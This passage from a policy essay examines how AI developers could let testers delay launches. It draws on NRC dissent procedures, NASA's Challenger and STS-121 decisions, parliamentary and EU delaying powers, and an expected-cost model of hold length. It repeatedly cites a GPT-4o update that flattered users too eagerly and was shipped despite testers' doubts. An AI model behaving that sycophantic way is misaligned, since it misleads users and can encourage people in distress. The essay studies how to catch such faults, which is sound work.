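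Lochbaum compares these figures with a survey at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because its owner had not yet repaired the safety culture. In that survey, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the NRC's own staff seem to have been about as wary as workers at the plant it was keeping shut. The NRC still holds companies to this standard. In 2026 it sent a formal letter to the nuclear company Holtec after an inspection found a "chilled work environment" (NRC, 2026).

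People who have objected report worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections. It also found that 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter thought that managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The group was probably small, because few people file objections in any year, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. But the inspector general's office substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews, so resentment is unlikely to explain all of the results.

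Staff may also judge the risk from what their colleagues do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that 53% of the workforce said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise a safety concern. The organization's *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes a member of an NRC focus group as saying "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur."

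Since at least 2000, the NRC had threatened to discipline anyone who retaliated, but in a survey released in 2016 its Office of the Inspector General again found staff worried about the consequences of using either route. Two years later, the NRC circulated a 100-page study of reprisal by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for many years (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Congress then required the agency by law to report what it was doing about the study's recommendations.

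A company can't tell from the number of filings whether its ladder works. Harrison makes this point about the NRC, where filings could fall either because managers were settling disagreements earlier or because staff had given up. The problem may well be worse at an AI developer. Federal employees have some legal protection against dismissal, while most American technology workers can lose their jobs at short notice. But a good AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, and so may be less afraid of dismissal.

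### The 2026 deadlines

The NRC overhauled both routes in March 2026. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions, it replaced the goal of 135 business days, which it had often missed, with a target of 11 to 21. These figures come from Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), which also reports that two pilot non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days.

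The time savings come mainly from a screening tool that ranks each objection by its importance for safety. The NRC puts more resources into the serious ones, checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and frees the reviewers from other work until they finish. Previously, they had to fit the review around their normal jobs.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, argues that the old process was slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Staff use the programme about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions, but each case can cause a long delay. Congress had also told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to look for ways to keep an objection's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety.

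*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on discussions with former NRC staff, including five commissioners and four executive directors. Its publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants more nuclear power, but the participants were not hostile to dissent. One said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO" (a differing professional opinion). They complained that the NRC had given every opinion equal weight, even when the objector only wanted a view on record. They pointed to an existing procedure that lets inspectors drop a question of very low safety significance, provided they record why and can reopen it if something new turns up.

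A faster review may not be a shallower one. The 2000 audit found that recommendations sat with a director for seven months, during which nobody was scrutinising them. A short review may even protect the objector. If a non-concurrence takes three months, a manager can find a compelling reason to sign early, but that is harder to justify when the answer is due in two weeks.

The screening is a bigger concern than the deadlines, because the two sides often disagree about how important an issue is. As one former commissioner told Lutz and Cole, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder." If the screener shares the decision-maker's view of the risk, a serious objection may get the short review meant for a trivial one. Harrison suggested in 2018 that objectors rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of their own concerns. A large gap between the objector's rating and the screener's would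 then be a good reason for a longer review.

The target for differing opinions is also very ambitious. Even 21 business days is only about a month for the whole process, and in 2000 only 11% of panels at headquarters finished their part of the process in 30 days. Reviewers with no other duties should do much better, but the pilots don't show that they can, because neither dealt with a differing opinion. The NRC may also struggle to spare the right people. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

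King says that the changes will not make reviews any less thorough. Public criticism has focused less on the deadlines than on political pressure on the agency. President Trump fired one of the commissioners in June 2025, and ProPublica reported in March 2026 that some staff feared they would lose their jobs too if they voiced dissent. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), King sits on a steering committee for the agency's reform with a legal adviser from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. As executive director, King also hears many of the appeals under the 2023 rules. A member of staff who objects to one of the rewritten safety rules could therefore be appealing to someone helping to steer the rewrite.

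Outsiders may eventually be able to check how the NRC handles such objections. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on the reforms, and for management's responses. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, gave the NRC 15 days to reply.

### Who is at the top, and is there time to reach them?

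An escalation ladder helps most when it takes an objection to someone who has less to lose from a delay. The NRC panel that reversed its predecessor's result had that advantage, and NASA tries to provide it through technical authority. But moving an objection up a level doesn't always achieve this, because senior managers can be just as committed to a programme as the people who run it.

NASA's dispute over Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft, shows how this can happen. Starliner developed thruster problems while taking two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, and NASA had to decide whether to bring them home on Starliner. NASA released a critical report on the mission in February 2026. According to Scientific American, staff outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program had felt particularly excluded from the discussions. Roberto (2026), who writes about how organisations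 make decisions, sees a familiar pattern of discouraged dissent and dismissed technical concerns.

Jared Isaacman, who had since become Administrator, said that leadership had failed all the way up to his predecessor, Bill Nelson. ArcaMax reports that he blamed the idea that NASA needed two companies able to fly astronauts, which kept coming up in a discussion that should have been about safety. An engineer who appealed as far as the rules allow would have reached Nelson. Isaacman was judging a predecessor's record, so his account calls for some caution. NASA did eventually bring Starliner back without its crew, as the cautious side wanted, but apparently without much help from NASA's leaders.

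At an AI developer, the chief executive is usually both the last person a tester could appeal to and the person most committed to the launch. A better last step would be a body that isn't responsible for the release date, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither company's published rules give testers a right to appeal to these bodies over an ordinary launch. Whoever hears an objection may still disagree with it, as NASA's Administrator did in 2006 when he approved a shuttle launch against the advice of his chief engineer and safety chief.

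Time is the other constraint, and it is much tighter in AI than in spaceflight or nuclear regulation. OpenAI released HH to all its users in two days. If a tester had objected on the first morning and each of three managers had taken two working days to respond, the answer would have come more than a week later, after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. An AI developer would need either a much faster ladder or a rule that delays the launch until someone has heard the appeal.

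## How long should a hold last before it expires?

The NRC's 2026 deadlines limit how long managers may take to answer an objection, whereas an expiring hold makes the launch wait for that answer. A company that wants to introduce holds must decide who may trigger one. If any tester can, testers won't need a manager's permission to stop a bad launch, but launches will stop more often, which is a reason to keep each hold short. The company must also specify what staff do during the hold, because otherwise they may just wait for it to end. At a minimum, someone should ask the objector what they noticed and run any check that could confirm it. The rule must also state who can renew the hold and on what grounds, because an objector who can renew it alone indefinitely has a veto.

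Such a rule might have let any member of the Model Behavior team delay the launch of HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, by three working days. The evaluation team would have spent those days testing for the fault the objector described. A manager outside the product team could have renewed the hold once if the tests had found a problem.

### Who has to act when the time runs out?

If the default at expiry is to launch, the launch goes ahead after the three days even if nobody has run a test or made a decision. To prevent that, the objector must get a test result or a renewal before the deadline, and may depend on other people for both. A tester who needs computing resources or an engineer's help can run out of time, while the product team, which wants to launch, has no reason to hurry.

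If the default is not to launch, the product team needs a decision before it can go ahead. The objector then has no need to hurry, and neither does any manager who would rather not sign anything.

Each default therefore lets one side win by doing nothing. A company can reduce this problem by letting the launch go ahead at expiry if staff have run the agreed check and found nothing, and extending the hold if they haven't run it. The product team would then have a good reason to lend the engineer. An objector could still drag out the check, so a senior manager would need the power to end the hold.

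### A simple model of the length

The following model is only an illustration of how the best length for a hold depends on a few quantities, none of which an AI developer can measure well.

Let p be the chance that the product has a fault, L the loss if the company ships it with the fault, and c the cost of each day's delay. If a fault exists, T days of checking find it with probability 1 − e^(−λT), where λ (lambda) measures how fast the checking works. Staff need five days on average to find the fault at λ = 0.2, and 20 days at λ = 0.05.

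A hold of T days costs cT. The chance that a fault exists and staff still miss it is pe^(−λT), so the total expected cost is:

cT + pLe^(−λT)

One more day of checking costs c and reduces the expected loss by about pλLe^(−λT). This benefit shrinks as the hold goes on, because staff become more likely to have found the fault already. The company should stop when the benefit has fallen to c, which happens at:

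T = ln(pλL/c) / λ

If pλL is at most c, even the first day of a hold loses more than it gains, so the best length for the hold is zero. The table applies the formula with p = 0.1 and c = 1, so L is measured in days of delay.

| | L | λ | Best hold | Chance of finding an existing fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that is fairly easy to find | 100 | 0.2 | About 3.5 days | 50% |
| Fault that is hard to find | 100 | 0.05 | None | 0% |
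| Fault that is hard to find, in a release that nobody can recall | 1,000 | 0.05 | About 32 days | 80% |

With the easy fault, launching at once has an expected loss of 10. The hold reduces this modestly to about 8.5, with 3.5 from the delay and 5 from the faults that staff still miss. With the hard fault, the first day of checking prevents only about 0.5 of expected loss while the delay adds 1, so the company should launch without a hold. If the company can't recall the release, as with a model whose weights anyone can download, a month-long hold is worthwhile even with the same slow checking, because each fault found prevents ten times as much harm. The expected loss falls from 100 to about 52.

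A credible objection can change these answers by raising p, the chance of a fault. In the hard case, a hold becomes worthwhile once p exceeds one in five. A company that had logged its testers' doubts and knew one tester was usually right could reasonably grant that person a hold and refuse one to somebody else.

As checking slows and λ falls, the best hold gets longer at first, because staff need more time, and then drops to zero, because each day finds too little. For any λ, the best hold is at most pL/(ec), where e is about 2.72. That maximum is about 3.7 days when L is 100 and 37 days when L is 1,000. A company that doesn't know how fast its tests work can therefore still set an upper limit from p, L and c alone.

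A hold is worthwhile only for the information it produces. If no check can bear on a worry, λ is zero and the best length for the hold is also zero, however large L is. If p × L is large enough, it may still be right to change the product or abandon it instead of launching it as is, but waiting a month won't improve that decision.

Some worries, like the testers' unease about HH, look untestable only because the company has no test ready. Time spent preparing a test counts against the hold. In the easy case, the hold's benefit outweighs only about 1.5 extra days of delay, so the hold is still worthwhile if staff need one day to set up the test but not if they need two. A company that keeps a stock of tests for vague complaints about tone can therefore justify holds that a company without them can't.

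The model also supports making the default at expiry depend on whether the check was done. After 3.5 days of checking for the easy fault without finding it, the chance that the product is faulty falls from 10% to about 5%, and launching is reasonable. If nobody ran the check, the chance is still 10% and the company has delayed the launch without learning anything.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that checkers never report a fault that isn't there, but people who spend three days looking for something odd in a chatbot will probably find it. If each day of checking a sound model has about a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, and each false alarm wastes ten days, the best hold for the easy fault falls from 3.5 days to about 1.7.

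The model also fixes the length of the hold in advance, although staff would normally stop looking once they found the fault. If the hold can end at that point, it makes sense to set a slightly longer limit, about 3.7 days for the easy fault and 34 days for the one in the release that cannot be recalled. The average hold will be shorter than these limits because some searches succeed early.

A week's hold may do a developer little harm when no competitor is about to launch, but a great deal when one will release a similar product that week. Product teams are likely to argue that every week is like that, so someone outside the team should estimate the harm. It may be modest for an update to an existing chatbot, since users still have the old version.

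### Releasing to a few users first

A company can also look for the fault by releasing the product to a small share of its users. Real users try things that testers don't think of, so they may expose a fault much faster. Suppose that a release to 1% of users raises λ for the hard fault in the table from 0.05 to 0.2. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the small release adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost. The best hold is then about 3.5 days, whereas without the small release no hold was worthwhile.

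A small rollout still leaves the other 99% of users waiting, so it does almost nothing to reduce the harm from delay. In effect, it is a hold with better testing. A company can include more users so that fewer have to wait, but this exposes more people to the fault.

The size of the group also determines which faults staff can see. A release to 1% of all users would include about 5,600 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, going by OpenAI's estimate of how common those signs are. That is plenty for a careful study, but also a lot of vulnerable people to expose to a model the company's own testers distrust. Volunteers in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised would at least know they were trying something unfinished, but people in crisis may be less likely to sign up.

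A rollout doesn't help if staff measure the wrong thing, as they did in HH's A/B test, which was already a small release. To test the objection, somebody would have had to read a sample of the conversations or score them for flattery. A company also can't release open weights to a few people and rely on getting them back, so the realistic choice for an open-weight model is between a long hold and no hold.

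### Delaying powers in government

Governments have used delays of this kind for more than a century. The lengths they chose are a poor guide for AI, because a law may last for decades and a chatbot update for months. Their rules for starting and ending a delay are more useful, because legislators and officials have had plenty of time to look for loopholes in them.

| | Who triggers the delay? | How long does it last? | What happens when the time runs out? |
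|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Lords | The Lords, by rejecting a bill or not finishing it | At least 13 months in practice | The bill can become law if the House of Commons has passed it again |
| EU standstill on national technical rules | Nobody, because it is automatic. The European Commission or a member state can extend it | 3 months, or 4 to 18 with an extension | The country may adopt its rule |
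| Section 114 report in an English council | The council's chief finance officer | Until the council has considered the report, which it must do within 21 days | The stop continues if the council has not finished |
| US Senate hold | Any senator | No fixed end | The majority leader decides how long to respect it |

### The House of Lords gave up a veto for a delay

The unelected House of Lords could once effectively veto bills from the elected House of Commons. After the Lords blocked the budget of 1909, Parliament passed an act in 1911 that left them able only to delay bills. A second act, in 1949, cut this delay from two years to one, spread over two parliamentary sessions instead of three, according to a UK Parliament history. *The Parliament Acts*, by the Institute for Government, explains that the conditions for overriding the Lords take at least 13 months to meet in practice.

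Parliament set the Lords' power to delay bills according to the stakes, much as the model implies it should. The Lords can delay a money bill, which covers tax or spending, for only a month, because a longer wait would do the most damage to government. They can still veto a bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. Such a bill would let members of the Commons put off the election that might remove them, so a mistake there would be hardest to correct.

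To override the Lords, the Commons must pass the bill again in the next session. If the Lords still don't agree and the Speaker, who presides over the Commons, certifies that the conditions are met, the bill goes for royal assent unless the Commons decides otherwise. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) describes this procedure, which supporters of a bill to let terminally ill adults choose to die were then considering using.

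The Commons approved the assisted dying bill by 23 votes in 2025, but the session ended while the Lords were still examining it in committee, after 14 days of debate. A bill of that type can't be carried over to the next session, as the Institute for Government notes. In September 2026 the Commons voted on an almost identical bill and rejected it by 286 to 270, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). If the first bill had become law automatically after a year, assisted dying would have been legalised.

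New information probably doesn't explain the change. Opponents raised coercion and weak safeguards for disabled people, and one of the members who switched sides, Janet Daby, said she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her earlier position. The delay gave her, at least, a chance to act on a doubt she already had. The model leaves out this benefit, which could also matter for a launch. An executive who had to approve HH a second time, a few days after the excitement over its A/B results, might have given the testers' unease more weight. But the second decision is not necessarily better, and the bill's supporters don't think it was in this case.

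The Lords' power to delay bills probably has more influence than the number of overrides suggests. The Commons has overridden them on only seven bills since 1911, apart from money bills. UK Parliament lists three more occasions, between 1913 and 1976–77, when the Commons sent a bill back for a possible override and the Lords accepted it. The Institute for Government thinks the Lords see little point in defeating a government bill when they know they will lose in the end. A tester might well stop using holds for the same reason if the launch always went ahead once they expired.

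A rule for AI launches should not copy the requirement that the second bill be identical to the first to qualify for an override. The only exceptions are updates for the passage of time and certain changes made by the Lords. The Commons can suggest further amendments alongside the bill, but England and Fox find that it has formally done so only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one. The Commons therefore has a reason to leave faults in the bill while it waits. A launch hold should encourage the product team to fix faults in that time.

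### The EU makes every draft wait

An EU country that drafts a technical rule for products or online services must send it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and wait three months before adopting it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) gives the Commission and the other countries this time to look for barriers to trade. If one of them issues a "detailed opinion" that the draft may create such a barrier, the wait grows to six months for most rules on goods and four for rules on services. The Commission can also block a draft for 12 to 18 months when the EU is preparing its own law on the subject.

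Nobody has to trigger the initial wait. This is attractive for an AI developer because staff may fear the consequences of objecting, as many did at the NRC, and a tester finds it easier to comment during a routine pause than to stop a launch that everyone else expects to go ahead. But the wait also delays sound drafts. In the year to September 2025, countries notified 787 drafts and received 83 detailed opinions, according to the European Commission's *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)*. Even if each opinion concerned a different draft, about 700 drafts waited three months without meeting a serious objection. The proportion was similar in 2016–2020, when 3,553 notifications received 455 detailed opinions, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the single market transparency directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022).

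An automatic pause before every AI launch would have to be far shorter, perhaps a single day after the hands-on test. A written objection could then extend it, as a detailed opinion does in the EU. A country that receives a detailed opinion must report what it proposes to do in response. For rules on services, it must also explain, where appropriate, why it can't take the opinion into account. It can still adopt its proposed rule when the standstill ends, but a rule that breaches EU law remains unlawful.

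Reviewers may use all the time they have. In one case in the European Commission's database, the Commission received a Belgian draft on 9 September 2025 and issued a detailed opinion on 8 December. Spain issued another the next day, and Belgium answered both on 10 March 2026. This is only one case, but a company should expect a five-day hold to take five days unless it gives reviewers a reason to finish early.

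If a country significantly changes the scope of a draft it has already notified, shortens the timetable, or adds or tightens requirements, it must notify the draft again, which restarts the standstill. Relaxing a requirement doesn't by itself restart it, so a country can usually meet an objection without waiting another three months. Under an equivalent rule for launches, a hold would restart when the product team adds a feature or retrains the model in a way that could cause new problems, but not when it makes a small repair the objector asked for. This rule is harder to apply to AI models, because retraining to fix one fault can introduce another.

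The EU also has a fast path for emergencies, such as a sudden danger to public health. The Commission, not the country proposing the rule, decides whether a case qualifies. A country that ignores the standstill gains little, because national courts can refuse to apply its rule to individuals, as the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* explains. A company has no such court, but it could set up its release system to block anyone from deploying a model during a hold.

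It is hard to tell how much all this improves the rules. Countries withdrew 29 of the 787 drafts, but the Commission's figures don't give their reasons. Countries are also supposed to send in the final text of each rule, which would show whether an objection had changed it, but they had done so for only 30% of the year's notifications. Some of the rest were probably still going through national procedures.

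### Senate holds have no fixed end

In the US Senate, a hold is a senator's notice to their party leader that they intend to object if a bill or nomination comes up for debate. The Senate's rules don't mention holds, and the majority leader decides whether to honour one and for how long (Oleszek, 2011, *Proposals to Reform “Holds” in the Senate*). Leaders usually take holds seriously because the Senate conducts much of its business by unanimous consent, and a senator whose hold they ignore can retaliate by slowing other business.

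A hold with no end date is useful as a bargaining tool. Senators have blocked bills and nominees they didn't oppose to win concessions on unrelated matters. A safety team might similarly hold up a launch to get more staff. A company can discourage this by requiring whoever places a hold to name a fault in the product and a check that could find it.

Senators and outside experts have proposed limits from 24 hours to 60 days. In 1973 the Democrats' policy committee agreed to honour most holds for only three days of session, but Oleszek knows of no record of whether this worked. Several later leaders said they would not respect indefinite holds, and Oleszek concludes that lasting changes have been hard to make.

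A 2007 law required senators to make certain secret holds public within six days of session. Some avoided this by withdrawing their holds before the deadline, and a colleague then placed a new one, which restarted the clock. A limit on each senator's hold is therefore not enough. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, proposed a total of 14 days for each nominee, however many senators objected. A company could likewise set a total for each launch, although it would need an exception for a new fault found on the last day. Another proposal would have allowed a 30-day extension only with the support of at least two senators who had not placed the original hold. A similar rule at a company would stop one tester from renewing a hold alone.

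### A council's stop lasts until the council has met

The chief finance officer of an English council must issue a report under section 114 of the *Local Government Finance Act 1988* if the council is about to spend money unlawfully or can't balance its budget. Under the act as it stood in 2001, the council immediately had to stop the conduct in question if the report concerned unlawful spending, or stop entering into new agreements that might cost money if it concerned the budget. The law treated the council as having no power to make a forbidden payment or agreement.

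The full council then had 21 days to meet and decide whether it agreed with the officer and what to do. It could not delegate this to a committee. The stop ended on the first business day after the council finished considering the report, even if it rejected the officer's view. If the council missed the deadline, the stop continued. Councillors who wanted to spend money therefore had a reason to meet promptly, and the officer couldn't prolong the stop by refusing to change their mind.

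During the stop, councils can still spend under existing agreements, and under later rules the finance officer can approve new ones that would improve the situation, keep it from getting worse or prevent it from happening again, according to Local Government Lawyer. A hold on a model could similarly leave the old version in service and let staff release an urgent security fix.

Finance officers have rarely used the power. The Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* counts two notices in 2000, none for the next 17 years, and 12 between 2018 and November 2023. Emergency support from central government has probably prevented others. This rarity is not surprising, because people commonly describe a notice as a declaration of bankruptcy, and the government may respond by sending in commissioners to run the council. A tester's hold would need to be much less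 dramatic, or testers would save it for disasters and not raise milder concerns about a model.

The stop also doesn't fix the problem that caused it. Croydon issued three notices, and Northamptonshire issued two in 2018 alone. Three weeks gives councillors enough time to face a deficit but not to remove it, and many councils have needed money or special permissions from central government afterwards.

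An AI developer could adopt the same default on a shorter timetable. An objection would stop the launch until the decision-maker had considered it and recorded whether they agreed, with a target of perhaps two working days. Missing the target would delay the launch further, so the product team would press for a decision instead of waiting for the objection to lapse. But a decision-maker in a hurry could read the objection, reject it and launch within the hour. To guarantee time for a test, the company would also have to set a minimum length for the hold or require the decision-maker to justify ending it before the test results arrived.

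## What does a signed written override add?

A decision-maker who ends a hold early, or launches after it expires, may not have to explain the decision to anyone unless the company requires a reasoned override. How much a signed rationale adds depends on what it must contain and who reads it. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, a manager signed a written rationale for launching that helped hide the engineers' view that launching was unsafe.

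### What belongs in the document

The document should begin with the objection, in words that the objector accepts as fair. Otherwise, the decision-maker can answer a weaker objection than the one made. The reply should address the objector's reasons, not just repeat the case for launching. An executive who cited A/B results to the testers of HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, would not have answered their doubts, which were about something the A/B test couldn't detect.

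The decision-maker should then describe the risk they are accepting: what could go wrong, who would suffer, how likely it seems and what nobody knows yet. They should also list the observations that would make them withdraw the product, and name someone to look for them by a certain date. One person should sign, because the members of a committee can each assume that somebody else decided. Somebody outside the launch team should read the document, preferably before the launch.

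A written override for HH would have fitted on a page. The testers would have written that HH agreed with users too eagerly and that nobody had tested for this. The executive would have replied that users preferred HH, but would have had to admit that users might prefer a model that flatters them. The executive would also have accepted the risk that HH would encourage people in distress, and promised to restore the old version if a sample of the first day's conversations showed more flattery than before. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have received a copy.

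A signed written override lets other people check the decision, even if writing it changes nobody's mind. Psychologists have run experiments on whether having to give reasons changes what people decide.

The table compares three launches that went ahead despite objections: the space shuttle Challenger, the later shuttle flight STS-121, and the companion chatbots Meta released in 2024.

| | Challenger, 1986 | STS-121, 2006 | Meta's chatbots, 2024 |
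|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the objection? | On charts that the top officials never saw | Handwritten on the flight certificate | In staff emails and messages |
| Who replied, and how? | The contractor's managers, in a signed fax | NASA's Administrator, aloud and in public | Unclear. Colleagues relayed the chief executive's views |
| What risk did they accept? | Managers thought a backup seal would hold if the main one failed | Loss of the shuttle, but not of its crew | None stated in the messages that became public |
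| What would have reversed the decision? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated for this flight | Nothing stated |
| Who outside the launch team read the record? | A NASA centre director, hours before launch | The public, ten days before the planned launch | A court, two years later |

### The fax that cleared Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

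Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had learned that afternoon that the forecast for launch time was unusually cold, about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past the main seal than on any other flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. On a conference call with NASA, somebody asked him to quantify this and he couldn't, though he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. Somebody else pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F.

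Boisjoly's objection was similar to the doubts about HH. In both cases, an expert had a reason to worry and could name a test that would help, but nobody had the results. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, still recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

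Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and had failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that no such proof was possible, because five of the seals held on the day of the launch. An override rule should therefore make the signer explain why the risk is acceptable, so the objector doesn't have to prove that the launch will fail.

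When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, another Thiokol vice-president, read out reasons for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the rationale and faxed it to NASA at Hardy's request. Boisjoly did not help write it and disagreed with some of it, but nobody had asked for his view by then. He also believed that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer, so he saw no point in going further.

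At about five the next morning William Lucas, the director of Marshall, asked how the matter had ended. He heard that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed a launch below 53°F but that everyone now agreed to launch, and he saw the signed fax. He told nobody higher up. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers were against launching.

The officials with authority to approve the launch never heard about the argument. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, spoke to the head of the shuttle programme late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought managers at his level had settled the matter. The Rogers Commission judged it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. People testifying after a disaster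 have good reason to say they would have stopped it, but the finding that nobody told them doesn't depend on that claim.

Kilminster's fax had a signature and a rationale, so it met the minimum definition of a reasoned override. It failed as a safeguard because it sent the managers' conclusion up the hierarchy without the engineers' objection. If Boisjoly had needed to approve a summary of his own position, the document would have had to record that he still disagreed. It would also have helped if NASA, which was making the decision, had signed instead of a contractor under pressure from a major customer.

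After another O-ring failure in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The head of the shuttle programme, the launch director and the senior official above them were all unaware of the constraint and the waivers. The same could easily happen at an AI developer if the manager who signs overrides is the only person who reads them.

### Two "no go" votes in 2006

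NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the wing. Before Discovery's STS-121 flight in 2006, engineers were worried about 37 small foam ramps that kept ice off metal brackets on the tank. They formally rated the risk as "probable/catastrophic", which meant that falling foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). No shuttle had previously flown with a system in that category.

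Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted against launching the shuttle. Each signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words of agreement above his signature and added a handwritten note. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote much the same, but also that he agreed with going ahead now that the Administrator, Michael Griffin, had accepted the risk.

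The notes record quite exactly what the two men objected to, though O'Connor admitted that they look contradictory. Both men thought the risk to the shuttle was too high for the programme's managers to accept, but that the risk to the crew was acceptable. O'Connor had also voted no partly to make sure Griffin made the decision himself. A yes-or-no vote would have recorded none of this. An AI tester might similarly accept a release to a small group of volunteers but object to a release to everyone, and could explain that on a form with room for a sentence or two.

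*NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (Kelly, 2006) quotes at length the reasons Griffin gave to the press. He argued that falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could attempt a repair or wait on the station for rescue. NASA had to finish building the station before the shuttles retired in 2010, so he was willing to risk losing a shuttle, although he would not want to continue the programme after another major accident. He disagreed with the engineers' rating. Others in favour of launching did not want to make another big change to the tank before flying it, since NASA had just removed a larger foam ramp.

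Griffin also defended his right to decide. If every flight needed unanimous agreement, he said, NASA wouldn't need an administrator. But he invited people to look for flaws in his reasoning, which they could do because he had given it in public. For example, an obvious weakness of the rescue plan was that the rescue shuttle would have had the same foam ramps, and there was no time to redesign them. O'Connor conceded that launching the rescue shuttle would be a difficult decision.

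Discovery took off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later, which is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 flights, the risk on any single flight was about 0.7%, so Discovery had a better than 99% chance of landing safely even if the engineers' rating was right. The roughly 17 flights that NASA still planned would together have carried a risk of about 11%, so they would most likely all have succeeded too. Mulloy had used a similar record to argue against Thiokol's engineers, telling the Rogers Commission that 24 flights had succeeded under the existing launch rules.

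A fairer test is whether Griffin's reasons were good given what he knew. He had heard both objectors in person, identified what they feared, and had a fallback that protected the people on board, though not the shuttle. In NASA's *STS-121* (2006), a record of the press briefing after the review, the shuttle programme's manager praised people's willingness to speak their minds. By these standards, the decision was much better than the one in 1986. It would have been better still if Griffin had signed a full rationale himself, since the handwritten notes explain the objections more fully than his reply.

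O'Connor and Scolese's decision not to appeal shouldn't count for much, because they would have appealed to Griffin, who attended the review. Companies that release AI models also can't always offer an equivalent of the space station, especially if they publish the weights.

### Piecing together a decision at Meta

In early 2024, Meta released companion chatbots that could hold romantic conversations with users. Its safety staff had objected to parts of the plan. Their emails and messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of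 safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta really wanted the product to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

These were clear objections from senior people, but the filings are much less clear about who answered them. In February 2024 an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March another employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls but the AI team's leaders had refused, attributing the decision to Zuckerberg. The documents the state cites include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself.

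Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico's attorney general of cherry-picking. He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users should not get explicit chatbots and that adults should not create underage chatbots for romance. The messages support both claims but are less favorable to Meta on parental controls, which the company later promised to build. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a version with those controls was ready.

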